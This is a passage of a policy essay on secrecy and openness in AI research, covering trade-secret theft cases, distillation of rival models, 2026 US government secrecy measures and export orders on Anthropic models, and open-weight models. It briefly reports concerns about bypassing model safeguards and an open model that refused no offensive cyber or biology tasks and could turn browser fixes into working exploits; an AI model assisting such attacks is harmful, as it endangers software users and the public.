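The closest parallel to Ding's case is that of Anthony Levandowski, which did not involve China. Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left in 2016 with confidential files and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months, longer than Ding's sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

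Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of ordinary trade-secret theft, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended to help Beijing. He received a 46-month sentence and a $100,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California.

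An Israeli citizen pleaded guilty in Arizona to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. The case had no apparent connection to a foreign state.

In a newer case that is still open, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, who was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

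### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's model without entering the rival's offices or network. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. They might ask for worked solutions to a million programming problems, for example. The new model can pick up much of the older one's skill at such problems, and its developers avoid the cost of producing the solutions. They do not obtain the older model's weights, code or training data.

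Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, but distilling a competitor's models is disputed. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

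Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in July. Distillation is standard, but that does not address the complaint that companies were breaking their terms of access. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that, according to one unnamed US official, Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. All three sources had some reason to favor their own account, and outsiders can't test either one by rerunning a company's training without the borrowed answers. It seems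 more likely that distillation is one factor among several, because a company still needs chips, skilled engineers and a capable base model to make good use of another model's answers. Distillation also helps a company catch up more than it helps it take the lead.

Distillation is legally quite different from what Ding did. Google kept its designs secret, whereas an AI company sells its model's answers to customers, who can read and save them. Federal trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, as improper in itself. The clearest claim against a distiller is usually breach of contract, which would be hard to enforce in China. A distiller that used fake accounts or stolen passwords could face fraud or hacking charges, but those would concern how it got access rather than the copying. The American agencies call the copying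 "industrial-scale", which describes its amount without specifying which law, if any, it broke.

### What restrictions on universities could have prevented

| What someone took, or allegedly tried to take | From where | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal designs and documents | Companies | Ding, Levandowski, Gong, the Arizona case |
| Private conversations | A company's conference room | The OpenAI engineer (not proved) |
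| Model outputs | AI services open to customers | The six companies in the September advisory |
| Published research | Journals, conferences and websites | None, because anyone may lawfully use it |

No grant rule, ban on joint papers or closure of a joint institute would have prevented any of these cases. Ding's application to a talent program would have mattered to an agency deciding whether to fund him, but he worked for Google and needed no federal grant. A list of risky Chinese universities would not have included Zhisuan, which did not exist when he began copying files. Export controls apply to companies, but they would not have stopped Levandowski from taking files to an American business.

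Visa restrictions are a partial exception, since refusing Ding entry to the United States would have kept him out of Google. But he worked there for three years before his first known upload, so screening him beforehand would not have revealed a theft. Visa rules did not apply to Gong, who was an American citizen.

Restrictions on universities may still be useful. Their supporters mostly want to prevent the transfer of military know-how through legal contact, which would never appear in a list of thefts. Universities also publish most of their results, so they have fewer trade secrets to steal. Prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative provide little evidence about either theft or the transfer of know-how, because many concerned undisclosed jobs and grants.

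Prosecuted cases are also a poor sample of theft in general. Google caught Ding after he had promoted his startup at an investor conference and then uploaded files from China. A more careful employee might have photographed a screen, memorized the main ideas or waited a year before joining a rival. Undetected theft leaves no record, and companies may not disclose the thefts they discover. Professional intelligence services presumably make fewer mistakes than Ding did, so prosecuted cases probably understate their share of the losses, but nobody can estimate that share from those cases.

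## Secrecy at AI companies and proposals to classify frontier research

AI companies can use access logs and searches to catch employees like Linwei Ding. The leading American companies have also published less since 2023, mainly to protect themselves from competitors. Some writers and officials want the government to impose secrecy as well. In 2026 the US government classified its standard for deciding which new models to review, cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, and consulted Anthropic and OpenAI on what to reveal about a discovery in cryptography.

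### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the main sources of its training data and the amount of computing used to train it. The company's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of this out, along with the model's design and training method, so readers could not learn from it how to build the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. The report did include GPT-4's results on many tests, but readers had to trust OpenAI's own check on whether test questions were in the training data.

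Two years later, in April 2025, the *Financial Times* cited current and former researchers in reporting that Google DeepMind had also begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval harder to get. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. Some also said it had become difficult to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rival models, a restriction with a commercial motive unrelated to security. The company said its policies still allowed its teams to publish.

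Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, gave them an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers revised some of the questions in between, which may explain part of the drop.

By 2026 companies were also restricting some models because of what the models could do. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model good at finding software flaws, only to selected organizations to look for security holes, and later released a public version with more safeguards. This kind of limit gives defenders a head start, but it does little to hide training methods, which Anthropic keeps secret anyway.

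### Proposals for state secrecy

A company that hides its methods from American competitors also hides them from China, but it may not be able to keep out a determined intelligence service. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state secrecy on these grounds in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development, which could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive military advantage. He thought companies were already working out the key ideas, with security little better than an ordinary start-up's. He estimated that stealing those ideas could help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

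Aschenbrenner wanted isolated data centers, strict staff vetting, and research done in rooms built for classified work. He thought companies could not manage this alone and predicted that the government would take charge of the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. His model was Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of print, though the benefit of that secrecy depended partly on a German mistake.

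In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The recommendation covered long-term contracts, funding for AI and data center companies, and priority access to supplies. It did not mention classifying research, though people often cite it as a call for secrecy because of the reference to the Manhattan Project.

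*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned that China would try to steal from or sabotage the leading laboratories and their data centers, and argued that a government project would fail unless it fixed their defenses first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month earlier, shared the concern about theft but opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, because China would notice it and might respond with sabotage.

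*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research for a different reason, to stop everyone, including the United States, from building superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit work on more efficient AI chips and on some methods that make AI more capable without more computing power. Sharing the results with an ally would be no more acceptable than sharing them with China. The proposal cites the Invention Secrecy Act and the "born secret" rule for nuclear information as precedents. It also relies on social pressure, assuming that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Even if that is true of most, a few who disagreed could undo the restriction by posting one paper.

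### What the law allows

Ordinary classification would do little to advance any of these plans, because it does not cover a training method that a company developed with its own money. But if Congress paid for the work through a program like the one the commission recommended, officials could classify the results because the companies would be producing them for the government.

The Atomic Energy Act covers privately funded work, but only if the subject is nuclear. If a chatbot generated a new nuclear bomb design for a user at home, the design could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, although the software that produced it would not be. Because the correct answers to many nuclear questions are secret, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has helped Anthropic test its models for nuclear knowledge.

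Congress would probably have to pass a new law to stop a private laboratory from publishing its research, and that law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In an opinion that later courts have relied on, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

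*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies these cases to AI, arguing roughly as follows. Classifying a type of research restrains no one until the government enforces the classification. Enforcement may require a classic prior restraint, such as a court order blocking a paper's publication. Courts have very rarely allowed such orders, and the main example is the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb article. A law classifying AI research would therefore need provisions that could justify a prior restraint in court, and the government would need hard evidence of the danger.

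The conclusion is sound, but *Progressive* gives it weak support because no higher court reviewed the trial judge's order. Congress could copy the nuclear rule's wording into an AI law without knowing whether the original was constitutional.

A rule that made researchers get permission before publishing would restrain them from its first day, even if the government never took anyone to court. A federal appeals panel reasoned similarly in 1999 in the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export license to post the source code of an encryption program. The panel found the licensing rule unconstitutional, but the full court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, without deciding whether the export rules were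 justified. Neither case settles whether model weights count as speech. Source code can explain an idea to a reader, but people learn little from reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

The evidence the government could offer would depend heavily on the research. A university group's paper on halving the computing needed to train a language model might benefit China, but only after Chinese companies had adapted the method, trained new models and put them to some harmful use. That is hard to describe as direct and immediate damage. If a paper gave a practical method for breaking a code that banks use, criminals could start using it the day it appeared. If any AI-era research could meet Stewart's standard, it would probably be research of this kind.

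The First Amendment also matters less than it first appears, because it protects people who want to speak. OpenAI and Google already keep their best methods secret and would have no reason to sue to publish them. The people most likely to sue are professors, small companies and developers of open-weight models. The government can also pay people to accept limits on what they publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, even though his book contained no classified information. The treaty proposal mentions a gentler approach, which is to control researchers by paying them well, and gives the example of Project Overcast, the program that brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War.

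### The June 2026 executive order

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which made part of the government's oversight of AI secret without classifying companies' research. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models."

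Under a separate voluntary framework, a company can ask whether its model is likely to qualify. If it does, the company can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

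Classifying the tests makes sense because a detailed account of which attacks a model can perform would help attackers, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. But the threshold is also secret, so a developer cannot work out alone whether a model will be covered. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) predicted that the process would operate as a classified intelligence function, with no public rulemaking. Outside researchers would then have no chance to object that the threshold was too high or too low.

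The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and decided not to publish it either. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went over it on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

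About two dozen groups that disagree on much else, including Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that security might justify withholding some parts, but objects that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller laboratories and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

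Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It wanted a quick answer because Congress might have to decide by the end of September whether to renew legal protections for a related cybersecurity program, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Officials withheld the framework under several exemptions, including the one for classified information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

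That is odd, because Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, had described the framework in August as unclassified, unlike the tests and thresholds. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain a few classified passages. In the second case, the government would have good reason to remove those passages and release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate anything for release.

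### The instruction to the testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and had been publishing some of its results. On June 9 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's account of the article, officials worried that advanced models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

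Members of both parties took the report seriously. In *CAISI Letter*, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the center publish as much as possible. He called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted the two agencies to work together. He also noted that the center had published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models to help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Commerce Department to explain why officials had blocked the reports. Neither letter contains the instruction, so the *Journal*'s sources remain the main evidence for it.

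The center continued to publish some of its work. On July 23 it and the UK AI Security Institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a new Chinese model. This does not mean that the center is free to publish what it finds in American models. Khanna also cited press reports that its recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own AI Action Plan had asked it to study. The center had lost two directors in four months.

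### The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said the only practical way to comply was to turn both models off for everyone.

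The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Reuters obtained the letter, which cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Anthropic said that the officials were concerned about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models.

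Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the directive most likely rested on the Commerce Department's power to "inform" a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export license. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking machines to particular Chinese customers, but it had never applied one to every foreigner in the world. Because the power already existed, the government did not need a new law, a classified threshold or a judge's approval to take two of the country's most advanced models off the market.

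On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model, even for "deemed export," according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Forlini reported that the company had meanwhile worked with officials to strengthen security. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the changes removed a serious danger. During the same 18 days, hospitals and banks could not use the models to look for holes in their own software.

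The order restricted the use of finished models but not the publication of research. An Anthropic engineer from France could not have used the model the company had just released, but could still have published a paper on how to train such a model if Anthropic had agreed.

### The withheld cryptography findings

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

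The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards to stop those models from helping people develop new attacks. They also plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it is for a cheaper training method. Everyone who uses the affected codes needs time to replace them, and a description of the attack would help criminals more than it would help most users, who can switch without knowing how the attack works. The secrecy is also voluntary, as the physicists' was in 1940, so it raises no question of prior restraint.

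The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and the statement itself warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Outsiders took only a few years to rediscover the public-key methods that British codebreakers were keeping secret. The companies seem to accept this, since they plan to replace the vulnerable codes quickly rather than protect the secret indefinitely. The secrecy also does not cover all of cryptography. Anthropic has recently published papers on lattice cryptography, another branch of the field, which it says are unrelated to these weaknesses.

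### Outside checking

Secrecy keeps outside readers from finding mistakes in research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this objection to the June executive order. The NSA director sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so outsiders lack the information to notice an error. If the test missed a dangerous ability, the public might learn of it only after an attack.

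The federation wants federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to review the tests, but does not ask the government to publish them. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision. This would answer much of the objection with a modest delay. The Corson panel worked in a similar way in 1982, when its members read secret intelligence and then published their conclusions. But cleared reviewers are few and often depend on the agencies they check, so they cannot replace thousands of researchers trying to break a new test in public.

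The cryptography findings have had some checking. The two companies reached them separately, and Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, The Record reported. Outsiders can test an ordinary model once it is released, even if they don't know how the company trained it. Withholding training methods therefore hinders safety testing less than withholding the model does, but it makes the causes of bad behavior much harder to find.

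### Foreign staff

American laboratories would lose many of their researchers if their work were classified, because foreign citizens generally cannot hold a US security clearance, with narrow exceptions. In a study of papers from a leading AI conference in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. This figure overstates how many would have to leave, since many have become citizens or permanent residents, but it gives some idea of how much the field depends on people who arrived as foreigners.

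Defenders of secrecy can reply that only a small group needs to know the most valuable methods, so a company could keep most of its foreign staff on other work. They can also point to the Manhattan Project, which made exceptions for refugees it relied on, such as Enrico Fermi. But the project failed to screen out some spies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, had passed British vetting, and Theodore Hall, another spy, was born in New York. Chenguang Gong, who took the missile-detection files, was also a US citizen, so a citizenship rule alone would not have stopped him or Hall.

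Separating staff by nationality would be awkward in a company where engineers use the latest model in their own work. Under the June 12 order, for example, employees without access to Fable 5 could not help fix it. Researchers who lose access can also take their skills elsewhere, as Qian Xuesen did when he went on to build China's missiles. Exempting citizens of close allies would reduce the damage, but it would not help the Chinese researchers who make up so much of the field.

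### Accountability

Officials who work in secret can make mistakes or play favorites with little risk of exposure. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks who would have the final say if the government and a company still disagreed after 30 days. Formally, the company could release its model anyway, but after June 12 it would have to consider that the Commerce Department might block the model by letter. The center also worries about developers who have donated to Trump's projects while lobbying him for exemptions.

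Anthropic's history with the administration added to the suspicion. In February the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses of its models, and a federal judge found that label unconstitutional. Just Security reports speculation that the June order singled out Anthropic for the same reason, though the Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration deny this. The official reason may well have been the real one, but the government made the question harder to settle by keeping the order secret.

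The best reply is that secrecy does not rule out oversight. Judges can read classified evidence in private, congressional committees can hold closed hearings, and inspectors general can investigate. The cryptography announcement also gave the public the practical information it needed while leaving out the method. But these checks work only if someone can use them. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether an invention secrecy order was appropriate. The export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency, so a company in Anthropic's position would probably have to sue on constitutional grounds.

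Executive Order 14409 contains none of the protections, such as court review and compensation, that Admiral Bobby Inman proposed in 1979 for limits on private work on codes. The Commerce Department shut down two models ten days after Trump signed the order, which weakens the argument that its process is voluntary and so does not need these protections.

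## The argument that openness is a strategic advantage

Accountability is one reason to limit secrecy, and some scientists and analysts also argue that openness helps a country compete. They say open research moves faster, attracts foreign talent, exposes mistakes, reveals what rivals are doing, and wins users. They also say the country best at using new ideas gains most when those ideas spread. Specialists disagree about how far this argument applies to China. In November 2026, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* presented experts' differing views on whether science should become more open or more closed to China.

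### Speed and talent

Some in the defense establishment have supported the claim that openness speeds research. A task force on secrecy set up by the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, found that the American lead in computers and microwave electronics grew after the government decided in 1946 to release wartime research. The task force, whose members included Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, also thought the Pentagon could benefit from classifying perhaps 90 percent less technical information. The computer and microwave examples are only suggestive, because American computer makers also benefited from large military budgets.

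In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that the claim holds for AI. Openness reduces duplicated work, but a company that can't keep an idea to itself has less reason to pay for the research. He thought a single laboratory becoming more open would plausibly speed up progress, whereas a rule pushing every developer toward openness could help or hinder it. The leading American companies have published less since 2023 and still advanced quickly, so a rich company may not need much outside help. Published work can also speed up a rival's progress as much as its authors' own.

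Bostrom made a stronger argument, that openness helps attract talent. AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because papers build their reputations, and the most capable young researchers probably have the most to gain. The Defense Science Board observed that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best people. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade if this continued. The Quincy Institute makes a similar argument about countries, crediting openness with drawing the world's best students to the United States.

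However, AI companies that publish little can still use high pay and computing power that no university can match to attract researchers. Some of the foreigners an open country attracts will also take what they learn back home.

### Mistakes and a view of rivals

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made the best-known argument about mistakes in a 1989 essay, "The Weapon of Openness." According to the summary in *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, he believed that people in a secret project cannot easily call on outside experts to settle a technical dispute, so managers choose whatever pleases their superiors or avoids embarrassment. Waste and corruption also grow because nobody outside can see them. Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well in a short emergency, when scientists bring good habits from open institutions, which would explain the success of the Manhattan Project. The American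 Physical Society's *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness* similarly gives "relentless, open criticism of mistakes and failures" part of the credit for American military technology.

Kantrowitz offered few examples, and private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing. A reader of the summary added that the National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades with no obvious decline. The agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking codes, years before academics did. The comparison with companies is not entirely fair, though, because customers soon find out if a product is bad, while a secret government program may go years without a similar test.

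The Quincy Institute emphasizes what Americans can learn about China. Scientists who work with Chinese colleagues may see results before publication and learn more about what Chinese laboratories can do. Joint work on earthquakes has also shown Americans how China collects data. Such knowledge matters more now that China publishes about 27 percent of the world's scientific articles, almost twice the American share. The benefit is probably smaller in AI, because anyone can read the papers and download many of the models. Chinese partners are also less likely to show visitors the work that most interests American officials.

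### Users and the spread of technology

A country that gives its research away can gain users, who then build their tools and skills around it. But people who use the research because it is free may never pay for it, and may leave when something better appears. The Quincy Institute argues that if the United States withdraws from joint research, it will lose influence over scientific norms to China and the EU.

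Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, holds the last premise. In past industrial revolutions, he told Wang (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, the leading countries were the ones that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily the ones that monopolized the newest inventions. That spread depended heavily on education and training. Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading technology, according to The Wire China. If he is right, America should gain more than China from the same published idea.

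Those industrial revolutions took decades. If Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, a country would have no time to benefit from being better at training engineers or modernizing its factories.

### A test of relative delay

The Defense Science Board recommended weighing two things before classifying a result: the advantage of keeping it from an enemy, and the advantage of faster American progress if it stayed open. This leads to a simple test. A restriction helps a country's lead only if it delays the rival by more than it delays the country itself:

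Change in lead = delay to the rival − delay to oneself

Suppose an American laboratory discovers a cheaper way to train models. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | A result the rival would soon find alone | A result the rival would not soon find |
|---|---|---|
| Rival can use it if it is published | After 1 month | After 1 month |
| Rival can use it if it stays secret | After 4 months | After 24 months |
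| Delay to the rival | 3 months | 23 months |
| Delay to American users of the method | 4 months | 4 months |
| Change in the American lead | 1 month shorter | 19 months longer |

Secrecy delays American research equally in both cases, because other American laboratories cannot use the method right away and outsiders cannot find its flaws or improve it. Secrecy is worthwhile in the second case because the rival would need two years to find the method on its own.

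The gain shrinks if the secret leaks. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information might stay secret for five years on average, but warned against relying on more than one year of secrecy for vital information. If the second result leaked after 12 months and the rival needed another month to apply it, the rival's delay would fall to 12 months and the American gain would fall to eight months.

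Academics soon rediscovered the British codebreakers' public-key methods, but Fermi's carbon measurement stayed valuable because of a German mistake. Officials have to guess in advance whether a result will soon be rediscovered or keep its value. The board thought that research usually wasn't worth classifying, and that secrecy worked best for detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. Even for those, it expected any lead to be temporary without further advances.

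The test covers only a restriction's effect on the lead. A restriction that passes could still be a bad idea if it held back medical research everywhere, and keeping a weapon from terrorists could justify a restriction that fails.

### What China gained from open-weight models

Chinese companies' open-weight models are the best current evidence on whether giving technology away benefits those who do it. Moonshot AI, for example, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights would let other organizations run the model on their own machines. Moonshot could therefore spread its model much further than its own computers allowed.

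Chinese models have won many users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. About 70 percent of new adapted versions were based on Chinese models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated systems may download a small model many times while a large company needs to download a model only once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reported a much narrower lead, with China accounting for 17.1 percent of a recent year's downloads and the United States for 15.8 percent.

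Researchers use these models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers on language models. In papers that used only one family of models, Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of open-weight use.

The financial gains are much smaller. A September 2026 survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that 89 percent of spending on open models went to Chinese ones, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). But open models made up only 4 percent of the companies' total spending on models. Ifeng Tech's *狂降95%成本* (2026) adds that the model developers are not the ones making the money.

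American companies have benefited as well. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, said it cut the cost of running its AI by about 95 percent when it replaced Anthropic's Claude with a DeepSeek model. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built on a Chinese open model. This fits Ding's view that a country can profit from technology it didn't invent if its companies are quick to use it.

The releases are also less open than they may seem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Chinese companies can therefore win users with a finished model and still keep secret part of how they made it.

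### How far behind open models are

The best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in early December 2026, and the best American one was about six months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a combined index and found when a closed model first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo matched one that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The true gap may be larger, because companies could have reached these scores sooner with unreleased models.

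Other estimates of the lag vary with the task and the test. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with an average of four months in general ability earlier in the year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so scores on them may overstate the ability of open models.

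Both sides cite this small gap. Advocates of openness can say that American companies already hide their best methods and have gained a lead of only a few months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had nearly caught up, leaving little point in debating who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos. Advocates of restriction reply that Chinese companies caught up partly by using American papers, American open models and the outputs of closed ones, and would be further behind if the United States had guarded these better.

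The gap between American and Chinese AI would look the same whether Chinese engineers found the methods themselves or copied them, so it cannot by itself show whether more secrecy would help the United States. If they found most of the methods themselves, more secrecy would mainly slow Americans down, but if they copied most of them, stopping the copying could lengthen the American lead considerably.

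### The case against openness

Critics of openness think China gains more than it gives. A country that is behind can skip the leader's failed experiments, and Chinese scientists read English far more often than American scientists read Chinese. This argument was stronger when China was clearly behind. China now publishes more research than the United States and makes the best open models, so Americans have more to learn from it. Studies of broken partnerships also found losses on both sides.

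The lack of reciprocity is a more serious problem. China restricts what data researchers can send abroad and limits foreign travel by some AI staff. The Quincy Institute proposes "smart openness," meaning continued cooperation with safeguards for the most sensitive research and guaranteed reciprocity, modeled on the two governments' 2024 science agreement. This could work for joint government projects, but it would do little for AI, because that agreement excludes critical technologies. Still, poor reciprocity does not show that the United States would gain by closing its own research, since an unequal exchange can be better than learning nothing.

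Some knowledge is dangerous no matter who has it. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Epoch AI found that a later version, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so Firefox's open development gave attackers a head start. An American restriction alone would not have stopped this, because the model was Chinese. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

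Free models may also reduce the money available for research. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism," Krywko reported. OpenAI has an interest in the question because it sells access to closed models. But Ball's concern resembles Bostrom's point that companies invest less when they cannot profit from their ideas.

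Bostrom worried mainly about safety. If every developer can see the others' methods, the leaders will be closer together, and a leader that stops to fix a safety problem is more likely to be overtaken. He therefore favored openness about safety techniques and goals but was much more cautious about code and scientific ideas.

### Sharing information about automated research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also separates what companies should share from what they should protect. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. They believed that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. In response, IFP recommended that companies publish how far this automation has gone and what risks it brings.

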